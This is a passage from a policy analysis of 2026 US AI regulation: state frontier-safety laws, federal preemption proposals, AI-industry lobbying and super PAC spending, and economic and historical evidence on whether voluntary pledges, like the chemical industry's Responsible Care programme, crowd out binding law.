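Two California bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check AI companies. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405, in the version described by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and sets minimum standards for audits that state laws require. Such standards could provide the test of auditors' independence that the White House accord lacks, but they would not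 apply to the accord's audits, because no state law requires those. Nor would they apply under SB 53, which doesn't require audits.

### Why companies accepted these laws

One explanation for the companies' support is that the pledges had made the laws easier to accept. Anthropic's letters are good evidence for this. The company had already applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable, and it compared the protocols in SB 1047 to the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. By the time SB 53 passed, most of the large American developers had published a framework. The law mostly required them to continue what they were already doing, and it applied the same requirements to competitors that had not published one.

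But this explanation does not fit 2024 well. OpenAI and Google also had detailed safety policies when they objected to SB 1047. Elon Musk publicly supported the bill, although his company xAI had not yet published a framework. A company with a framework could comply more cheaply, but having one did not determine whether it supported the bill.

The other explanation is that companies backed mild laws to prevent stricter ones. The content of the laws fits this well. Both California and New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases before OpenAI or Anthropic supported the bills, and neither state's law contains SB 1047's liability provisions. A mild state law also gives Congress a model for a mild national one. However, direct evidence of motive is missing, and the explanation fits Anthropic less well than the other companies because Anthropic had asked California to make developers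 share liability for catastrophes.

The bills probably changed more than most companies' views did. OpenAI's shift is harder to explain this way, because in 2024 it argued that frontier safety was a federal matter, an objection that applies to mild state laws as much as to strict ones. Yet it later supported state bills on frontier safety, including New York's. It may have changed its mind because Trump had revoked the federal order and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. Or it may have objected in 2024 partly to the contents of SB 1047, though its letter barely discussed them.

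## The campaign over federal law: preemption, lobbying and election money

Congress can override state laws on frontier AI. Since early 2025 the Trump administration and much of the AI industry have tried to override state AI laws, and both sides of the dispute have spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Companies that had signed the same safety pledges took opposite sides. OpenAI's president helped fund the main group that wants a national rule to replace state laws, while Anthropic funded that group's main opponent.

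### What preemption would leave in place

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, because the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. The effect on states depends on the kind of law Congress passes. A national ceiling sets one standard and stops states from demanding more, while a national floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. A moratorium stops states from regulating without setting a national standard.

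If Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and nothing else, California could no longer fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and New York could not demand a report within 72 hours of an incident. Developers would still have to obey general laws, such as those against fraud and deceptive advertising, and the EU AI Act would still cover the models they sell in Europe. But the only US rules written specifically for frontier safety would be voluntary: the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks.

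If Congress removed state AI laws through a moratorium, leaving only the pledges, the pledges would not have crowded out the laws. They could still make a moratorium easier to defend, since its supporters could say that companies would still have some rules.

### From a moratorium to a floor

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the US government offer regulatory relief in exchange for collaboration, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Five months later it made a similar proposal to Governor Newsom. Both times OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for lighter binding duties. This is close to what critics mean by safety-washing, except that OpenAI made the offer openly.

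Congress first tried a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The first White House pledge was almost two years old by then, and senators still did not see it as making state laws unnecessary. The vote counts a little against the idea that pledges crowd out law, but many state AI laws concern matters that the pledges barely touch, such as hiring software.

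President Trump then used an executive order, on 11 December 2025, to tell the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money in a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

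None of these measures can repeal a state law by itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But an administration can make a state law harder to keep. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado may also have had its own reasons.

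The main House proposals of 2026 combined preemption with federal duties. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

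On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

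On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would set a floor instead. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would stay in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day rule. Other comparisons would be harder, such as whether a state law with heavy fines protects people better than a federal law with compulsory audits.

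Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for a single national rule. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and its president, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent requirements could be especially costly for small businesses. This is a serious argument about AI rules in general, but it is much weaker for frontier safety, where California and New York have similar laws that apply only to large developers. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but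 most of that is extra tax revenue it assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

Members of both parties oppose preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He still thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### Registered lobbying

Companies disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table shows the totals for four companies in 2026. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, a campaign group, and the second-quarter figures from Issue One, a political reform group. Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the other third-quarter totals come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

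| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $9.4 million on lobbying and Microsoft about $5.6 million. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. Nvidia's totals are not strictly comparable with those of Anthropic and OpenAI because it uses a different accounting method. According to Infobae, this is why a watchdog estimated the three companies' third-quarter spending at $7.5 million, while their filings show $5.8 million.

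A lobbying total doesn't show which side a company took. As Exame points out, a company that lists a bill in its disclosure may support some parts and oppose others. In the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The antitrust protection would make it easier to keep the 2023 White House pledge to share information about risks.

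### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network of this kind, launched in August 2025 to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose those it considers a hindrance to the industry, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Four people have given most of its disclosed money:

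| Donors | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | $25 million |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists the 2025 gifts. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker based on FEC data, lists the February gifts. According to the tracker, the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million in total, so these four people gave about 93% of it.

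Press totals for Andreessen Horowitz's donations differ for several reasons. The 2025 filing lists the firm's $25 million once under the firm's name and again as $12.5 million for each founder, so adding up every line counts the gift twice. Some reports predate the second gift. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) correctly reported $12.5 million for each man. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports a combined $50 million, which matches the filings. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, credit the two founders with $116 million, but that figure probably includes donations to other political groups.

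Leading the Future claims to have raised much more than its filings show. It said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its main committee reported receiving only $50.3 million in 2025, and Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. The larger totals include affiliated groups, such as the nonprofit Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. They may also include promised money that had not arrived. The public filings do not show the source of roughly $60 million of the $140 million.

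The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Reuters reported that Anthropic had given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called preemption of state rules "too blunt", and he gave the network $1 million himself. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The committee named Public First (2026) reported receiving $4.9 million in the first half of 2026, so here also a single FEC filing covers only part of the money.

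*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a network's other work, the network can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

Public First, which supports AI regulation, reported spending more on the 2026 midterms than Leading the Future, which spent about $54 million. That contradicts, at least for 2026, what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, told Infobae, which was that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects more broadly that a few rich donors on either side can drown out ordinary voters.

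The donations are good evidence of what the donors want, but they do not show that a pledge weakened any law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same pledges, yet OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing campaigns, so signing a pledge is a poor guide to political spending.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent more to support him. Sledge, using FEC records, put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million in his favour. NDTV Profit reported $15 million in his favour, for a total of about $23 million. The higher figure may come from Public First's own accounts.

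Bores finished second. His defeat could not stop the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed six months earlier, so the spending against him was more likely meant to warn other legislators. Sledge describes the model, which the cryptocurrency industry developed in 2024, as building up a large fund, spending it against candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. A legislator who might otherwise sponsor an AI bill now knows that doing so could attract $8 million of hostile advertising.

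The race is awkward for OpenAI because the company expressed support for the RAISE Act when the governor signed it, yet its president funded a group that spent millions to defeat one of the law's authors. The Brockmans donated nine months before the primary and may not have known how the group would use the money, but the group was openly hostile to state regulation from the start.

The campaign did little to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The campaign also cost Leading the Future money. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The bills state legislators introduce in 2027 will show more clearly whether the race made them more cautious.

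### Brockman's donation and the accord

Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI on 29 September 2026. At the same time, Leading the Future was using his money to help elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI. Reuters found the group spending in at least 48 House and Senate races, and quoted it as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and the filing does list them as individual donors. This answers the charge that OpenAI paid for the campaign, but not the criticism that Brockman promised voluntary controls as OpenAI's president and personally funded opponents of restrictions. His political views probably also influence the company's.

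Leading the Future says it wants candidates who will support "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and Build American AI has run advertisements asking Congress for a national standard. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone could fund the group in good faith if the framework put real duties on developers, but the group's choice of candidates makes it harder to believe that it wants such a framework. It backed Andy Barr, who supports blocking state AI laws, as well as Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, who both campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation. These positions are compatible with a federal law but don't commit the candidates to a strong one.

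The Brockmans gave the money a year before the accord existed, so the accord was not part of a plan already in place when they donated. By the end of September 2026, the New York Times had reported that they had abandoned their second gift. Brockman may have changed his mind about regulation, or only about how much being associated with the group would hurt OpenAI. Either way, critics can fairly say that he endorsed a pledge while his money was funding opposition to binding rules, but that does not show that the accord itself held back a law.

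### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and raises the donors' success rate. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

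Leading the Future's network spent about $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both will be able to vote on whether federal law should override the kind of state law they wrote.

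Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most voters with strong views on AI were probably thinking about data centres and jobs, so the result was not a referendum on preemption. But public opinion did limit how much influence the money could have. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor, but he ended up supporting state AI regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

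The money may be more useful for blocking a federal law than it was for winning elections. An AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and President Trump could still veto it. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes. A bill to preempt state laws would need 60 too. If neither side can get them, existing state laws will stay in force and states will be free to pass more. Lau and colleagues think states may do so faster than Congress, now that Democrats have taken full control of six more states.

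## How voluntary pledges can crowd out law: models, experiments and the chemical industry

Signatories of AI pledges have cited them several times when arguing against a law, but there are hardly any cases in which a pledge clearly decided the outcome. Research on environmental regulation is more useful here. Economists have worked out when a voluntary standard should prevent a law, and the American chemical industry ran a large voluntary programme while the government required chemical plants to report their pollution.

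### The cheapest pledge that prevents a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, adapted a model from the economics of competition, where an established company may act in advance to keep a rival out of its market. In their version the rival is the public, and politics takes the place of the market. People who want a law have to find one another, raise money and lobby, which costs them something even if they win. In simplified form, the model has three steps:

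1. Companies choose a voluntary standard.
2. The public looks at the standard and decides whether to pay the cost of organising for a law.
3. If the public organises, it gets the law. If not, the voluntary standard stays in place.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising for it would cost 30. If companies adopt a standard worth 60, the public will still organise, because the law would add 40. But if the standard is worth 70, the law would add only 30, which just covers the cost of organising, so the standard is enough to prevent the law. In general, the smallest sufficient standard is worth the value of the law minus the cost of organising.

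Companies will offer this standard if it costs them less than the law would. If the law would cost them 80 and the voluntary standard costs 50, they save 30, and the public is exactly as well off as if it had campaigned and won. The standard has then crowded out a law without harming anyone. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* accepts that crowding out can be beneficial because self-regulation can reduce transaction costs, but only if the companies' initiative is genuine.

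If the companies promise a standard worth 70 and keep only half of it, the public gets 35 instead of the 70, after costs, that it could have had by organising. This can happen only if the public believes the promise. If it knew the companies would keep only half, it would organise, because the law would add 65 at a cost of 30. If people instead think the companies are equally likely to keep all of a promise or half of it, they will expect to get three quarters on average, so they will hold out for a promise worth about 93. The harm from a broken pledge therefore depends on whether the public can see if companies comply.

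The more organising costs, the weaker the standard companies need to offer. If it cost 60 instead of 30, a standard worth 40 would be enough, and if it cost more than 100, the companies would not have to offer anything. Companies gain from making campaigns for regulation more expensive, which is one way to understand Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores. But once campaigners have spent the 30, they can't get it back, so only a standard worth the full 100 would give them a reason to stop. This may be part of why the AI pledges did not stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047. The bill's supporters had been campaigning for months when OpenAI cited the pledges against it.

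The claim that the public loses nothing also depends on the model treating the public as one person. In practice, a few campaigners bear the burden of organising, and everyone else benefits from the law without contributing. Most people therefore lose out when a standard worth 70 takes the place of a law worth 100.

Maxwell and colleagues tested one part of the theory with data on toxic chemicals. They took rising membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies reduced their releases in response. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when threatened with regulation, but doesn't show that their restraint prevented a law.

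Later work complicates the model in two ways. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added time and consumer boycotts. In their model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay, so even a law that eventually passes may come later because of a pledge. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, looked at agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest help to companies that meet a goal. He argued that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a pollution tax infeasible, rather than a cheap way to pre-empt regulation, as earlier papers had treated them. If he is right, such a pledge displaces very little regulation, because the government couldn't have passed anything stronger. The White House accord of 2026 fits his description fairly well,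 although much of the opposition to a law came from the president.

### What experiments found about support for laws

The model assumes that people want a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation group Audubon) and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

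The result for officials probably matters most, because they are closest to the people who write laws. The result for activists is more surprising, since one would expect committed campaigners to see through a modest offer.

The effect is also a bit stronger than the simple model predicts. Survey respondents give up almost nothing by supporting a law, so in the worked example only a pledge worth close to 100 should change their answer. If even modest programmes have an effect, the reason may be that people infer the industry has the problem under control, or think a strict law is no longer worth its cost to the economy. Companies would then need to offer less than the model suggests.

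But a pledge faces less scrutiny in a survey than in a real dispute, where opponents would explain what the companies had left out and newspapers would report when a company broke its word. A person's answer a few minutes after reading about a programme is also weak evidence of how that person will vote two years later.

The two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* produced a partly opposite result. When companies announced changes to their practices, public support for legislation could increase, perhaps because the announcement made people think the issue needed regulation. The effect varied with political orientation.

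These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the proposed laws were different. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than what companies had volunteered, while the other experiments concerned laws requiring practices the companies had already adopted. A pledge could plausibly make people more willing to require what it already contains and less willing to go further. This would fit the American states, where legislators turned safety frameworks into law but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. However, the governors and companies involved had other reasons to prefer the milder bills, so the experiments offer only a possible explanation.

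### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started its programme, Responsible Care, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accidents also hurt the reputations of careful companies, and no company could repair its reputation alone.

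In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and it remained committed to keeping outsiders from intervening in the industry. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for the results. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

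Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. Nobody from outside had to check the results. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote their study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

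The Seoul commitments similarly rely on each company's own judgement. The main difference is that chemical plants had to report their emissions to the federal government, so outsiders could check whether members were getting cleaner.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used those reports to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

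In 1990, companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. King and Lenox had expected companies with poor records to be more likely to join, since they have the most to gain from a programme that makes all members look alike. Over the following years, members improved more slowly than non-members.

That last result is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record in other years. This comparison had limited data, since it depended on companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that membership made companies worse, and were more confident that it had not made them better. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

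The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. One interpretation in the study is that Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it, in which case the pledge mainly affected companies that had not made it.

Any study of this kind has to account for dirtier companies joining, which makes members look bad whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 using instrumental variables, a method that isolates the part of a company's decision to join that is unrelated to how its plants would have polluted anyway. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reviewed the debate and grouped this study with King and Lenox's among those describing voluntary programmes as counterproductive. They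 also cited research that found such programmes quite effective.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years with a similar method and found that membership improved safety. The method assumes that regulators' pressure on a company over pollution affected its accidents only by making it more likely to join. That assumption is open to doubt, because a company under pressure may replace old equipment and prevent some accidents whether or not it joins.

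If both results are right, companies may have worked hardest on what the public would notice. An explosion makes the news, but few people outside research and campaign groups look up a plant's routine emissions. This is roughly what we would expect from the model if companies can break part of a promise without many people knowing.

### When outsiders began to check

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had its own reasons for changing the programme. According to Quality Digest, performance had levelled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognised or supported Responsible Care, which led to calls for independent oversight. Members argued intensely about whether to let third parties certify them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered King and Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced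 the old codes with a modern management system and that the recent UN summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised the programme. Responsible Care was therefore still bringing the industry some legitimacy when the best-known study found no benefit from it.

Certification became mandatory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King praised the industry for introducing outside checks and a system for disciplining members. He said newer research seemed to show a positive effect, with members more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste. But King and his colleagues published that research in 2005, so it provides little evidence about a requirement that began the same year. He also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of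 chemical production. A company could benefit from this whether or not its production had become less dangerous.

Two later studies tested certification directly, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in all, and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant average effect on accidents.

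This gives reason to doubt that outside audits will fix the AI pledges. A likely explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a proper management system without checking whether its plants emit less. The White House accord could have the same problem, because its auditors will check controls against standards the companies write themselves.

King and Lenox thought that effective self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders", and contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry. Nuclear operators also had a voluntary body that inspected them, but it was backed by a federal regulator. The body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The EU's code of practice for AI resembles this arrangement because the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model. Britain's AI Security Institute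 is informed but cannot penalise anyone.

None of these studies measured whether Responsible Care prevented legislation. The best clue comes from Quality Digest, which reported that 87% of the programme went beyond American regulatory requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The programme therefore did not stop regulators from acting on most of what it covered, though we can't tell from these figures whether it delayed or weakened the new rules.

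### How well the model fits AI pledges

The model depends on the public having a realistic chance of getting a law. It is therefore most useful for understanding pledges by companies facing a particular bill, such as SB 1047, and of little use for understanding the pledges governments made to one another, since no treaty on frontier AI was close.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies also act before the public decides whether to press for a law. A chemical company that has installed a filter can't cheaply undo it, but most AI pledges concern what companies will do with future models, and companies can change their minds, as Anthropic did about pausing. Publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor is closer to installing a filter, though both cost much less than holding back a finished model. The public has less reason to accept an AI pledge in place of a law than to accept a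 pollution standard that is already working.

AI companies also don't act as a single industry. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, and only six companies signed the accord. If the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues carry over to AI, pledges that some companies haven't signed should reduce the demand for law less than a universal pledge would. The experiments may not carry over very well, because AI was a new issue when the pledges began and voters may have had weaker opinions about it than about pollution. By November 2026, though, most voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good, so the pledges can't have reassured them much.

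AI pledges least satisfy the condition that compliance be visible, especially when they involve promises such as protecting model weights. Precautions against rare disasters are particularly hard to judge by results, because a careless company has the same record as a careful one until something goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face made one failure visible. Calls for legislation followed in Britain, much as the model predicts, but the government has not introduced a bill.

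In the worked example, a public that discovers a broken promise can still organise, and loses only what it missed in the meantime. That loss may be tolerable for a pollutant that does its damage slowly. It is bigger with frontier AI, because several generations of models would be released during a three-year delay in passing a law, and no later law can undo a catastrophe.

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care were not cleaning up faster than non-members. They could check this only because the federal government had required plants to report their emissions, starting two years before the programme began, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has only the beginnings of such a record, in the incident reports that California and the EU now require. A stronger duty to disclose would make it safer for the public to accept voluntary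 standards on everything else, so companies that want to be trusted to regulate themselves have good reason to support one.

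## When nonbinding international rules became law, and when they did not

The companies in Responsible Care answered to one federal government, which could pass laws over their objections. For most agreements between governments, no legislature can override the states' objections, so a nonbinding rule usually becomes law only if the states concerned later consent to it. Governments agreed to make the rules on trade in hazardous chemicals binding, but for more than thirty years they have not agreed to do the same for forests.

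### Why negotiators choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal explain the choice of soft law mainly by how difficult it is to reach an agreement. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise their work, the difficulty rises with the number of parties, uncertainty about the facts and obstacles to ratifying a text at home. States also bargain longer and harder over a text that will bind them. The extra effort is worthwhile when cooperation brings large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. Otherwise governments may prefer a nonbinding text that they can revise as they learn.

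Shaffer and Pollack think this account pays too little attention to conflict. Scholars often model cooperation between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all comply but each is tempted to cheat. Monitoring helps prevent that cheating. But suppose two governments want a common food standard, and each gains 3 if both adopt the standard it prefers, 1 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they fail to agree. Once they have agreed, neither has a reason to cheat, so monitoring adds little. The government that got 1 still has a reason to reopen the question, and it can do so easily with a nonbinding text from a friendlier organisation.

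Shaffer and Pollack argue that states have a motive to use soft law against hard law when they disagree over who should bear a rule's burdens, and an opportunity when organisations have overlapping authority. If there is only one organisation and it works by consensus, any state that benefits from the existing rule can block a rival text. States that are sure of their interests and have enough support will prefer a binding counter-rule, while the others settle for soft law.

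In the dispute over genetically modified food, the United States favoured the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules required a scientific risk assessment for import restrictions. The EU preferred to work through the UN's biodiversity convention. The conflict also made members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes nonbinding food standards, less flexible because they worried about how the WTO would use their decisions. Soft law can therefore lose its main advantage once negotiators expect someone to enforce it.

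### Hazardous chemicals: from a voluntary procedure to a treaty

In the 1970s a company could sell a pesticide abroad after its own government had banned it, often to countries with little capacity to assess the danger. For years only the United States had an active programme to warn other governments about such exports. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. Peter Hough describes the code as inspired by the 1984 Bhopal disaster. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with guidelines on information about chemicals in trade.

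In 1989 the two agencies added a procedure called prior informed consent, which works in four steps:

1. Experts select a chemical that governments have banned or severely restricted, and circulate a document on its hazards.
2. Each importing country decides whether it will accept the chemical, and on what conditions.
3. The agencies send these decisions to all the other countries.
4. Exporting countries make sure that their companies respect the decisions.

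No international treaty made these steps compulsory until 2004. FAO and UNEP had avoided creating the kind of rival schemes that Shaffer and Pollack worry about. In 1989, FAO recorded that UNEP's text was "fully compatible" with its own.

Pressure to make the consent procedure binding came largely from the Pesticide Action Network, an alliance of nongovernmental groups. According to Hough, the chemical industry opposed this at first but came to support it in the early 1990s, after the network's campaign. The alternatives to a treaty probably helped persuade it. *Stopping Toxic Trade*, an editorial in Multinational Monitor (1989), rejected the consent procedure as too weak and demanded an export ban. Members of the US Congress proposed such a ban for pesticides that were illegal in the United States, and in 1992 the European Community made the consent procedure compulsory for its exporters.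 Under a treaty, companies could keep selling wherever the importing government agreed, and competitors in other countries would face the same rule.

According to FAO's guide to the Rotterdam Convention, the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro recommended a legally binding procedure, FAO's council authorised a draft in 1994, and UNEP's governing council authorised negotiations in 1995. Governments met five times between March 1996 and March 1998 and adopted the convention on 10 September 1998. It entered into force in February 2004, once fifty ratifications were in, more than eighteen years after the original code. In the meantime, governments continued a voluntary procedure and identified 15 more chemicals for it.

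The voluntary stage saved the negotiators a lot of work. A joint expert group had met eight times and agreed on 27 chemicals, and the treaty included all of them. Before the treaty, countries also had several years to practise making import decisions and passing them on.

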